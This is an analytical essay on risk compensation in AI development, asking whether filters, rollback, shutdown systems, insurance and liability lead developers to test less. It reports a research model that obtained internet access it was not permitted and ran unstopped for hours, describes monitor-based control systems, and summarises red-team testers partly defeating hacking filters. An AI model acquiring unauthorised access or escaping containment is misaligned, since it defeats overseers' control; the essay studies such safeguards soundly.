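An AI developer knows it has backstops, because it builds or buys them and pays to run them. Many American drivers with antilock brakes didn't know their cars had them. But within the company, the engineers who run an output filter may know which attacks get past it, while the executives who choose a release date may have seen only the percentage of attacks it blocks.

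Backstops can also make a release seem less dangerous. OpenAI, for example, said that its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But a developer gets less reliable feedback about its safeguards than a driver, who learns what better brakes can do each time the road is slippery. The developer can count the requests its filter blocked but not the harmful ones that went unnoticed. A month with no known failures could mean that the filter works well or that nobody has detected its failures.

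Developers have a clear motive to test less, because testing costs money and each week of delay postpones the revenue from a new model. Competition can add to the pressure. The developer also controls most of the relevant behaviour, including how long to test, which testers to hire and how many people can use the model. Outsiders can see the release date more easily than the quality of the tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the related point that insurers often find it harder to judge how carefully a firm works than how much it does.

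Elvik's question about earlier care also applies to AI developers. A developer can compensate for a better filter only if concern about danger was already making it test longer or hold something back. The change may be large if the company was withholding a model because of its hacking ability and the filter persuades it to release that model, but a company that would have released the same model after the same tests anyway has nothing to change.

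All four of Hedlund's conditions therefore hold for a typical developer, as they do for a NASCAR driver. That is a good reason to look for compensation, but we can't infer from it whether the offset would be nearer 0.2 or 1.

### Committees and written rules

Drivers can adjust without deciding to. A taxi driver may gradually follow other cars more closely because nothing bad has happened. At a large AI company, someone usually has to propose a shorter test or a wider release, and others have to approve it. This takes time, so the public may get the full benefit of a new backstop until the company next revises its plans.

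A committee can also include people whose job is to object. At OpenAI, for example, the board committee that oversees release decisions has twice formally requested a delay, according to its chair. But each member of a committee may assume that someone else has checked the backstop, and managers' bonuses or careers may depend on an early release. So it isn't obvious that a group will compensate less than one person would.

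Written rules can limit compensation if they fix the amount of care. If a company must complete the same tests whatever filters it has, it cannot test less when its filters improve. In the care model, a compulsory minimum reduced the offset from 1 to about 0.09. But a rule like OpenAI's, which permits the release of a dangerous model once its safeguards are good enough, lets a company compensate without breaking its own rules.

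How much people compensate also depends on whether anyone enforces the rules. In Hedlund's account, traffic laws leave drivers free to compensate because the police rarely enforce most of them. A company that writes its own safety rules can usually rewrite them too, so those rules restrict it less than a law with inspections and penalties would.

One advantage of written rules over a driver's judgement is that they can outlast the people who learned from an accident. Out of more than 43 drivers in NASCAR's top series in 2015, Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers who had raced when drivers were still dying on the track. The author worried that the rest, with no memory of that danger, would take it less seriously. A company can also lose its experienced staff, but a required test stays in place until someone removes it.

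### When other people bear the harm

A racing driver who crashes may die. The people who decide to release an AI model are unlikely to suffer much physical harm from it, and their company may bear only a small part of the cost.

In the care model, such a company does not compensate more than a driver, even though it has less to fear. The table shows the results if the developer bears all the damage, a tenth of it or a hundredth. It uses the earlier example, with the curve e^(−x), a flaw that does 100 units of damage and a backstop that catches 90 per cent of flaws.

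| Share of damage borne | Care without backstop | Expected harm | Care with backstop | Expected harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.61 | 1 | 2.30 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 2.30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The developer that bears a tenth of the damage takes less care from the start, so expected harm is ten times as high. Its offset is still 1, because it cuts its remaining care when the backstop arrives. The developer that bears a hundredth of the damage was already taking no care, so it has none to cut and the backstop delivers its full benefit.

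A low offset may therefore mean that a company values safety enough to keep testing or, worse, that it never did much testing. In the table, the developer that doesn't compensate poses the greatest danger to the public. Regulators assessing the safety of a release should look at the remaining harm as well as how the company responded to its backstop.

A company probably bears a larger share of the damage for some kinds of harm than for others. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying a product that often fails them, so a developer has some reason to fix such faults even if nobody sues. People who never used the model can't put the same pressure on the developer. The difference is greatest for rare disasters, because a company may sell its product for years without one and gain few customers by preventing it.

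Backstops also differ from seat belts in whom they protect. A seat belt protects the driver, who may then endanger pedestrians. An AI backstop mainly protects the public, and it lowers the company's risk only because less harm means fewer legal claims and less bad publicity. If the company compensates by taking more risks, the extra danger falls on many of the people the backstop was meant to protect. Some of them may get no benefit from the backstop, such as people threatened by a kind of attack that a filter doesn't recognise.

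Preventing accidents avoids part of this problem. Traynor (2003), in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, concluded that rules designed to reduce the number of accidents reduce the harm to other people. For AI, the closest equivalent is a rule requiring better testing before release, which makes a flaw less likely to reach anyone.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make a company bear more of the harm it causes. If a developer that used to bear a tenth of the damage has to pay for all of it, the table implies that it will raise its care from 2.30 units to 4.61, and expected harm without a backstop will fall from 10 to 1. The fall is the same with the 90 per cent backstop. The developer still compensates for the backstop under full liability, but expected harm is much lower.

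Liability works only if the company can pay. A firm with 10 units of assets can lose no more than 10, even if it is fully liable for 100 units of damage. In the model, such a firm, which lawyers call judgment-proof, takes the same care as a developer that bears a tenth of the harm.

Insurance can make the problem better or worse, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the law requires the firm to insure against all 100 units of damage. If the premium is the same however carefully the firm works, the firm gains nothing from care and takes none, so expected harm rises to 100. If the insurer can observe the firm's care and charges the expected cost of claims, each improvement in care reduces the premium. The firm then chooses 4.61 units of care, as if it had to pay for all the damage itself, and expected harm falls to 1.

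The fixed premium causes moral hazard, and there is evidence of this among drivers. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. Using instrumental variables, they found that insurance increased traffic deaths.

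Trout lists ways insurers can counter moral hazard. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, adjust premiums to the risk, inspect safety practices, refuse cover to careless firms and reject claims after gross negligence. They can also fund safety research, as American car insurers do jointly through an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. They don't always succeed, and Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win business or encouraged customers to treat safety as a formality.

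An insurer could also change how a developer divides its effort between tests and backstops. Checking that a filter is running is probably easier for the insurer than judging whether testers looked hard enough for unknown dangers. If the insurer lowers the premium for using a filter but not for better testing, the developer has an extra reason to rely on the filter.

AI developers already have some insurance, but it mostly covers smaller losses. According to Trout, existing policies may pay when a model gives wrong information, introduces a software fault or helps cause physical damage. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Almost all policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout on a single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

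Trout then asks whether developers could pay for such a catastrophe themselves. He uses a loss of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much. When he was writing in 2025, such a loss might have bankrupted smaller AI companies, but some have since grown enormously and his figures for them are out of date. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash in case of an accident.

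He expects insurance to help more with other problems, including overconfident founders. A developer that overrates its backstop will take too little care even if it is liable for every loss. An insurer that has to pay when the backstop fails has a reason to check it independently, and the developer could learn from a high premium that the insurer is less confident. But insurers would have little experience from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they could be wrong too.

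Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The companies would then share the cost of a disaster at any one of them, so each would have a reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the idea, although he says his employer didn't fund the research.

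### Safety rules for another firm

Liability and insurance act on a developer's own losses, but a rule for one of its business customers can also change how much care the developer takes. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer stopped investing in safety once the specialist adapting its technology had to meet a legal minimum.

Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires in this way only if its minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached without it. A rule that applies to the developer alone doesn't backfire in this way. Moving first lets the developer leave work to the specialist, but it can't pass on its own legal duty.

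A stronger rule for both firms can improve safety and raise their profits. In the earlier example, each firm added 1 unit of safety without a rule and earned 3. Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 2 from the developer and 4 from the finished product. Each firm then adds 2 units at a cost of 4 and receives 8 in revenue, so it earns 4. The firms don't reach this outcome without the rule because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue. The rule lets each firm invest more without worrying that the other will take advantage by doing less.

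A similar problem could arise if a regulator required the businesses that use an AI model, but not its developer, to filter its answers and monitor its use. The developer might then do less safety training, expecting its customers to catch the failures. If the customers' filters were weaker than the training they replaced, the public would be worse off. Separately requiring the developer to test the model would limit how much safety training it could cut.

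## Rollback: testing less when a release can be undone

A developer that can withdraw a faulty AI model quickly risks less by releasing it early. Other software companies have faced a similar choice for decades, because they can repair most programs after selling them. Economists have modelled how this affects release dates, and Google has an explicit rule for trading some reliability for faster releases. There is much less evidence on whether companies test less when they can undo a release, and very little of it comes from AI developers.

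### How a developer withdraws a model

Rollback is simplest for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. When the developer installs a new version, it keeps the old one ready to run. It first sends a small share of users' requests to the new version, a practice software engineers call canarying. It also decides what would make it stop, such as a rise in errors or complaints. If that happens, it sends all requests back to the old version. Otherwise it increases the new version's share in steps until everyone has it. The developer can still switch back later, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model.

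Sending a small share of requests to a new version first reveals common faults while most requests still go to the old version, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and the new version gets 1 per cent of them. A fault that spoils one answer in a thousand will appear about a thousand times on the first day. But a dangerous fault that affects one request in 10 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing that day. Once the new version handles all requests, that fault will occur about ten times a day.

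Switching back to the old version of a model changes only the answers to later requests. It does not recover stolen money or restore files an AI agent deleted. People keep the answers they have copied and can pass them on or use them to train another model. Rollback also does not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The old version has its own faults, including any that the new version had fixed.

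The value of rollback therefore depends on how quickly a fault does its damage. Suppose a fault does 1 unit of damage a day for 100 days if nobody acts. Withdrawing the model after 10 days prevents 90 of the 100 units, so rollback works like the 90 per cent backstop in the care model. If the fault does all its damage on the first day, withdrawing the model after 10 days prevents none of it. A developer that cuts its care from 4.61 units to 2.30 because it expects slow damage would face expected harm of 10 instead of 1 if the damage were immediate.

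### Selling first and fixing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled a software company that can release a program early with more bugs or later with fewer. The company can fix bugs after release by issuing a patch. Writing the patch costs money, but sending it to a million customers costs almost the same as sending it to one. In the model, a company with more customers therefore has a stronger reason to release early and patch later.

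A simplified example shows why. Suppose another month of testing would remove a serious bug, but each customer would lose a month's use of the program, worth 2 dollars. If the company releases now, the bug will do 1 dollar of damage to each customer before a patch arrives, and the patch will cost 500,000 dollars to write. Suppose also that the company bears all these costs, because customers pay less for a program that is late or faulty.

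| Customers | Cost of testing for another month | Cost of releasing now and patching |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| 500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 |

The company does better to keep testing if it has 100,000 customers and to release now if it has a million. Physical goods are different because the maker has to repair each one. If the fault were a bad part that cost 3 dollars to replace, releasing now would cost 4 dollars per customer and waiting would cost 2, regardless of the number of customers. Market size likewise has no effect on the quality of physical goods in the model by Arora and colleagues. They also find that, when costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods does, but invests more in support afterwards.

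In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) found that a company that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market earlier. This is close to what risk compensation predicts for rollback. In the example, suppose a faster repair cuts the damage to each customer from $1 to 50 cents. Releasing early then pays for any company with more than about 333,000 customers, down from 500,000.

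The model implies that a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so releasing a program with known bugs is not necessarily careless. The example can show how market size produces this result. Suppose a million people could benefit from the program, but the monopolist charges a price that only 400,000 will pay. Testing for another month costs the monopolist 800,000 dollars and releasing now costs it 900,000, so it keeps testing. If all million people had the program, releasing it now would save 500,000 dollars, so society would be better off getting the buggier program a month sooner.

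That conclusion can change if the bug hurts people who aren't customers. Suppose criminals can use it to take over customers' computers and attack other people, doing 2 dollars of damage to outsiders per customer. With a million customers, releasing now costs society 3.5 million dollars and waiting costs 2 million. The company would still release now, because its own costs haven't changed. The monopoly result therefore gives little support for releasing an AI model early if the model's failures would mostly harm the public.

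AI developers also have competitors. In the 2003 version, when two firms compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it invests more in patching them.

*Patching the Cloud* extends this work to software that the seller runs itself, as the developer of a hosted AI model does. This seller bears a larger share of the costs of defects than one whose customers run the program on their own machines. In the paper's model, it releases its software earlier, with more defects, and then fixes a smaller proportion of them, yet makes a larger profit. This differs from the care model, where a developer that bore more of the damage took more care. Even so, the number of defects left after patching may be lower than would be socially efficient, so here too a buggier release doesn't necessarily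 mean too little care.

Patches can fail. Hurley (2022) lists several faulty ones, including one the software company VMware issued in October 2021 that attackers could get around. Jerry Murphy, an analyst at the research firm Nemertes, told Hurley that companies rush out new features and patches without testing them fully, partly because customers with a problem need help at once. A company that relies on patches may therefore test the patch less than the original program. Rollback largely avoids this danger because people have already used the version it restores.

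These models predict what a profit-seeking company would do, but they are hard to test. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several companies' software and found that competition affected how quickly the companies issued patches. But patching speed doesn't show how thoroughly a company tested its software before selling it, or whether it would have tested more if patching had been harder.

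### Google's error budgets

At Google, some teams deliberately reduce testing when a service has been reliable. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how Google manages its online services, explains the rule they use, called an error budget. Product managers set a reliability target for a service, and a monitoring system measures its actual reliability. The budget is the amount of failure the target still allows, and developers may release new versions as long as some of it remains.

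For example, a service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability has a budget of about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If a bad release stops the service for 13 minutes, 30 minutes remain for the rest of the period. Google usually sets quarterly targets and counts failed requests instead of minutes, because at least part of a service is nearly always running somewhere. A service with a daily target of 99.99 per cent and 2.5 million requests a day can fail to answer 250 of them.

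When much of the error budget is left, developers can take more risks, such as testing less or releasing more often. When it has nearly run out, the developers themselves ask for more testing, because an empty budget would delay their next launch. A team may also slow its releases or roll them back. Failures that the developers did not cause, such as a network fault, use up the budget too. According to Google, this works only if the engineers responsible for reliability have the authority to stop a launch.

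Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. It reasons that users hardly notice very high reliability, since their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. A team that greatly exceeds its target has therefore wasted chances to add features or cut costs.

An error budget turns something like Wilde's risk homeostasis into company policy. Suppose a team is allowed 43 minutes of downtime a month, and each bad release stops the service for 20 minutes before somebody rolls it back. The team can have two bad releases a month and stay within the budget. If a better rollback system cuts each interruption to 5 minutes, the team can have eight. Total downtime is 40 minutes either way, so if the team has all eight, its users get new features sooner but no extra reliability, and the offset is 1. Google could keep some of the improvement as reliability by raising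 the reliability target when rollback gets faster.

Google Cloud (2018) reported that, in Google's experience, releasing new versions of software was one of the top causes of outages. A team that has used up its error budget can therefore make its service much more reliable by releasing less often.

An AI developer could use an error budget for ordinary breakdowns, but relying on one for misuse would be dangerous. Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, easy to count and roughly equal in importance. In Google's example, an address book that sometimes fails to show people's photographs can keep running while engineers repair it, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be appropriate to shut the whole service down. By the usual measure of availability, an AI model that promptly helps someone plan an attack has handled the request successfully. The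 developer would have to count such answers separately and might not want to allow even one.

Google's description shows that a large software company accepts compensation as reasonable and has a procedure for it, but it gives no figures for how much less a team tests when its budget is large. A team might use a spare 30 minutes for an extra release that it tests as thoroughly as any other, which would be the second form of compensation.

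### Firefox's change to six-week releases

In March 2011 Mozilla switched from releasing a major version of its web browser, Firefox, about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. On the new schedule, users would not have to wait long for the next version to fix a bug. If that had made Mozilla's developers less careful, Firefox should have become less reliable.

Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, compared versions of Firefox from before and after the switch. They used crash reports from 2010 and 2011, which the browser sent to Mozilla automatically, and the bug reports that Mozilla staff had linked to them. They found no significant difference in the number of crashes per day, or in the number of bugs found after release once they allowed for how long each version was current.

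Other results were less reassuring. After the switch, Firefox had typically been running for 360 seconds when it crashed, down from 660. Developers fixed bugs faster, but they fixed a smaller proportion of them and left harder ones for later versions. Khomh and colleagues also cite a complaint that, by August 2011, nobody had touched about 2,600 bug reports since Firefox 4 came out five months earlier.

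These changes may have had little to do with care. Two Mozilla engineers who commented on the findings offered other explanations. One said the company now had about 30 experimental branches of the program running at once, and thought most bugs came from merging them. An engineer also pointed out that several big projects had started after Firefox 4, which had been a "crisis time" for the company. The drop in running time, the engineer said, might have coincided with the new schedule by chance.

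We also can't conclude that quality stayed the same. Some of the older versions produced 200,000 crash reports a day and others barely 10,000, so a moderate change in quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 Firefox tests, most of them manual. They found that the testing workload increased after the switch to rapid releases. Risk compensation predicts less testing, but the total is a poor measure of care because Mozilla was now releasing almost nine major versions a year instead of one. Even if total testing had doubled, each version would have had less than a quarter as much as before. The amount per version is also a poor measure, because each version contained fewer changes and needed less testing.

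Mozilla also still tested each version before releasing it to everyone. Under the new system, a version spent at least 18 weeks in three test stages, with about 100,000 users in the first, a million in the second and 10 million in the third. It then went to the browser's 100 million or more ordinary users. This is a slower form of the canary release described above, and it gave Mozilla three chances to catch a bug while most people still had the previous version.

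Firefox is also an imperfect test of rollback because Mozilla started releasing more often to deliver new features sooner, partly to compete with Google's Chrome, and not because repairs had become easier. Quicker repairs came with the new schedule. To detect risk compensation, researchers would need a case in which a company became better at undoing its mistakes and nothing else changed. Mäntylä and colleagues also reviewed other research on rapid releases. They found that companies used them widely, even in some highly critical fields, but that there was little empirical evidence for the claimed advantages or disadvantages.

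### OpenAI's system for stopping research models

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system for stopping its own models quickly. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks the jobs that use models in the company's research, including training and evaluation, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Control Room does less than rollback, because it stops a model without restoring an earlier version.

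凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the training job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again.

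Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, but not the models the company offers to the public. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, the public models run on a more centralised system that already has ways to take a model out of service and deal with emergencies. Control Room therefore gives OpenAI no reason to test its public models less, except perhaps indirectly, if the company becomes more confident about the research that comes before a release.

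An incident in September 2026 shows why a company might want such a system. An OpenAI research model got limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

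If the same thing happened again and someone ordered a halt as soon as they saw the alert, the model would run for about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of that time would pass before anyone noticed the problem. Since a halt takes only 35 seconds, OpenAI would gain more from detecting problems sooner than from halting faster. A developer that considered only the 35 seconds would overestimate its protection.

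OpenAI appears to have become more careful as its ability to stop models improved. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated the incident. OpenAI also added barriers in two independent layers of its network. A model must now pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it in their ordinary work, and another before its release to the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says that structured safety documents should be required before any advanced training run of this kind continues.

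This is some evidence against strong compensation, but it has an obvious weakness. The September incident and the earlier one involving Hugging Face had alarmed the company, which responded with both better backstops and more care. A driver who has had a near miss may likewise buy better brakes and slow down. To know whether the brakes affected the driver's speed, we would need to know how much the driver would have slowed down with the old ones. OpenAI might have added even more checks if it had been unable to build Control Room.

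OpenAI has also relied on a new monitoring system to return a risky model to internal use. Before relying on this backstop, the company tested it by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But the test used failures the company already knew about, so it is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

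The best evidence on whether rollback leads AI developers to test less would be how long a developer spent testing each model, both before and after it became able to withdraw models faster. No developer seems to have published these figures. Even if they showed that testing got shorter, the reason might be that a competitor was about to release a model, or that software now does in a day what took people a week.

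It would also help to know how often developers have considered withdrawing a model and decided against it. A withdrawal loses revenue and can disrupt businesses that depend on the new version, so a company may hesitate even if switching back takes seconds. If companies often hesitate, rollback protects the public less than its speed suggests. Developers of open-weight models can't roll back a release, so comparing their testing with that of other developers might show whether rollback leads to less testing, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

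## Output filters: releasing models that would otherwise be held back

An output filter can stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it, whereas rollback takes effect after a model has started to cause harm. A developer that trusts its filter may therefore release a model it would otherwise have held back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in June 2026, two months after it had withheld from the public a model with similar hacking skills.

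### How a filter works

A filter can read the user's request, the model's answer or both. Some filters also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a two-stage filter against hacking. First, a small detector called a probe checks the activations in every conversation. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block. The probe needs little extra computation because it uses calculations the main model has already made, and the slower second check runs only on the few conversations the probe flags.

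To train the filter, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking, made variations on them, and added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts mostly on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible.

When the filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Businesses that use the model through an API receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have also chosen to fall back on the older model. Most users whose requests are blocked by mistake therefore still get an answer, though a weaker one.

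Developers must decide how suspicious a conversation has to look before the filter blocks it. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A lenient setting blocks 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest, or about 1,000. A strict setting blocks 99 of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000. The strict setting therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern biological weapons but not if they concern spam.

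A second stage can improve this trade-off by re-examining everything the strict setting flagged. If it recognises 98 of the 99 harmful requests and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones, only about 500 people are wrongly blocked.

Anthropic chose a strict filter, putting wide coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and said it would reduce the mistakes later. The filter also blocks work that could serve either attackers or defenders. Anthropic therefore achieved the earlier release partly by making the product less useful, which is different from making it less safe.

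### When the safety argument rests on the filter

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards will stop people from using it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a change from the first argument to the second. Until about May 2025, AI companies said their models did not have dangerous abilities. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. They relied on filters to prevent misuse and on computer security to prevent theft of the models.

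A company can argue that a model is safe to release because it can't help attackers or because a filter stops them. The second argument fails if the company overestimates the filter. Suppose the company will release a model only if its expected harm is no more than 1 unit, and a new model would do 100 units of harm if anyone could use it freely. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the harm brings it down to 1, so the company releases the model. If the filter actually stops only 95 per cent, expected harm is 5. The same mistake would make no difference if the model couldn't help attackers anyway. The filter also has to improve as models become more dangerous, since a later model that could do 1,000 units of harm would need a filter that stops 99.9 per cent.

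One advantage of relying on a filter is that a company can assume a model has a dangerous ability and still release it. Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has such an ability, and a company that can release the model only if it doesn't has a reason to read the results favourably. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it would.

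Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their filters, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards and xAI's assurances were dubious. He also thought model theft was a larger danger than misuse through a company's own service. Filters don't protect against theft, because a thief can run the stolen model without them.

Anthropic says that safeguards can change how closely it examines a model. If it has the protections needed for a model that passes one of its danger thresholds, it may go into less detail about whether the model really passed, a question it then describes as "less load-bearing". This resembles taking less care because of a backstop, although Anthropic was describing how much detail its analysis would contain, and it still tested Mythos 5's dangerous abilities at length. It also now had the filter to test, so some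 of the effort may have moved there.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld it from general release largely because of these skills. Organisations that maintain important software could use it, but only for security work. Anthropic added that its scaling policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, had not required this decision.

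In June it released a new model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They have the same parameters but differ in their safeguards and in who can use them.

| Model | Released | Who could use it | Filters against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Selected partners | Watched for misuse but did not block |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | A small number of trusted partners | Lifted |
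| Fable 5 | June 2026 | The general public | Blocked requests or passed them to Opus 4.8 |

Fable 5 also has new filters for biology and chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on its answers, and for work on building the most advanced AI models.

It is usually hard to know which model a developer would have released without a backstop, but the case of Mythos Preview comes close to showing it. Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the danger that had kept the earlier model from the public remained. But in June Anthropic had filters ready to block misuse, which it said enabled it to release Fable 5 safely. Partners had also had two months to repair their software, and competitors may have added to the pressure to release. Even so, this is strong evidence that the filters led Anthropic to release a more capable model. Anthropic had planned this, saying in April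 that it was developing the safeguards a general release would need.

Whether the public was less safe as a result depends on how well the filters work. On a test of exploiting security holes in a browser engine, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 steps. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already public. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to defeat similar filters on Opus 4.8. They succeeded on two individual tasks but found no method that worked generally.

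The UK's AI Security Institute had more success. Within hours its testers got answers to single questions about hacking, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Their tests were still running when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect, and promised to update them quickly if someone published a general way past them. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore also depends on Anthropic noticing such a failure in time.

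Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapon to be low but, even with the filters, higher than for any of its previous models. Some of that increase would have occurred without a public release, because a hostile government might steal the model from Anthropic's computers. Anthropic also said that the filters greatly reduced the risk compared with releasing Fable 5 without them, but that comparison doesn't measure how much of this reduction the company offset by releasing a stronger model.

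### Faults that the filters did not cover

The filters cover only certain subjects. Anthropic also tested how often the models avoided giving harmful help in 16 other areas of its usage policy, such as violence. Without further instructions, there was no clear difference between Fable 5 with its filters on (96.9 per cent) and Mythos 5 without them (97.1 per cent).

Anthropic relied on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, to address some faults in these areas. It reported room for improvement in parts of child safety, and some behaviour that was worse than before in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the system prompt in its own app had largely dealt with both, and that it was working on a training fix for future models.

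The table shows how often Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout a long test conversation.

| Subject | Without the app's system prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 58% | 96% |

Without a system prompt, Mythos Preview had scored 70 per cent on suicide and self-harm, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. The new models did about as well as Opus 4.8 on child safety.

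Like a filter, a system prompt changes what users receive without changing the model's parameters, and it is much quicker to alter. Anthropic could therefore release the model before repairing it. But the new prompt protects only people who use the model with it. Anthropic encouraged businesses that build their own products on the model to add similar instructions. The prompt also worked less well on one fault, the model's tendency to agree with users that self-harm is an effective way to cope. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the release if it had been unable to change the prompt.

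### The pause in November

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. Eadicicco writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Amodei also delayed training of the company's next model.

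The pause shows that a company relying on filters can hold models back when it thinks the filters are too weak, just as a driver slows down when the brakes feel poor. The pause also suggests that once the filters improve, Anthropic will presumably release models it is now withholding. How much of the safety gain this offsets will depend on how risky those models are compared with Anthropic's existing models, with both under the new filters.

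*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that contained the announcement, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as which safeguards developers install and how they test them. Amodei also proposed legislation that would block models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If "corresponding" means that safeguards must improve just enough to keep the risk constant, the law would allow an offset of 1, much as Google's error budgets do. A law that required total risk to fall with each new model would let the public keep some of the benefit.

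### The mountain guide

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described the model as its best-aligned so far, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as the company intended. It also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more dangerous places. Anthropic wrote that these factors "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

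In the terms used for road safety, the guide's caution has an offset above 1. If the experienced guide halves the danger of any given climb but leads climbs that are three times as dangerous, the clients face 1.5 times the danger they faced with the novice. The guide's caution should have cut the danger by half, but the danger rose by half, so the offset is 2.

But the comparison mixes the effects of the guide's skill and caution. Clients choose the harder climb mainly because the guide is skilled, and might choose it even if the guide were no more careful than the novice. Only the part of the change that comes from trusting the guide's caution is risk compensation. Similarly, a more capable AI model is worth using on harder tasks, whatever its safety record.

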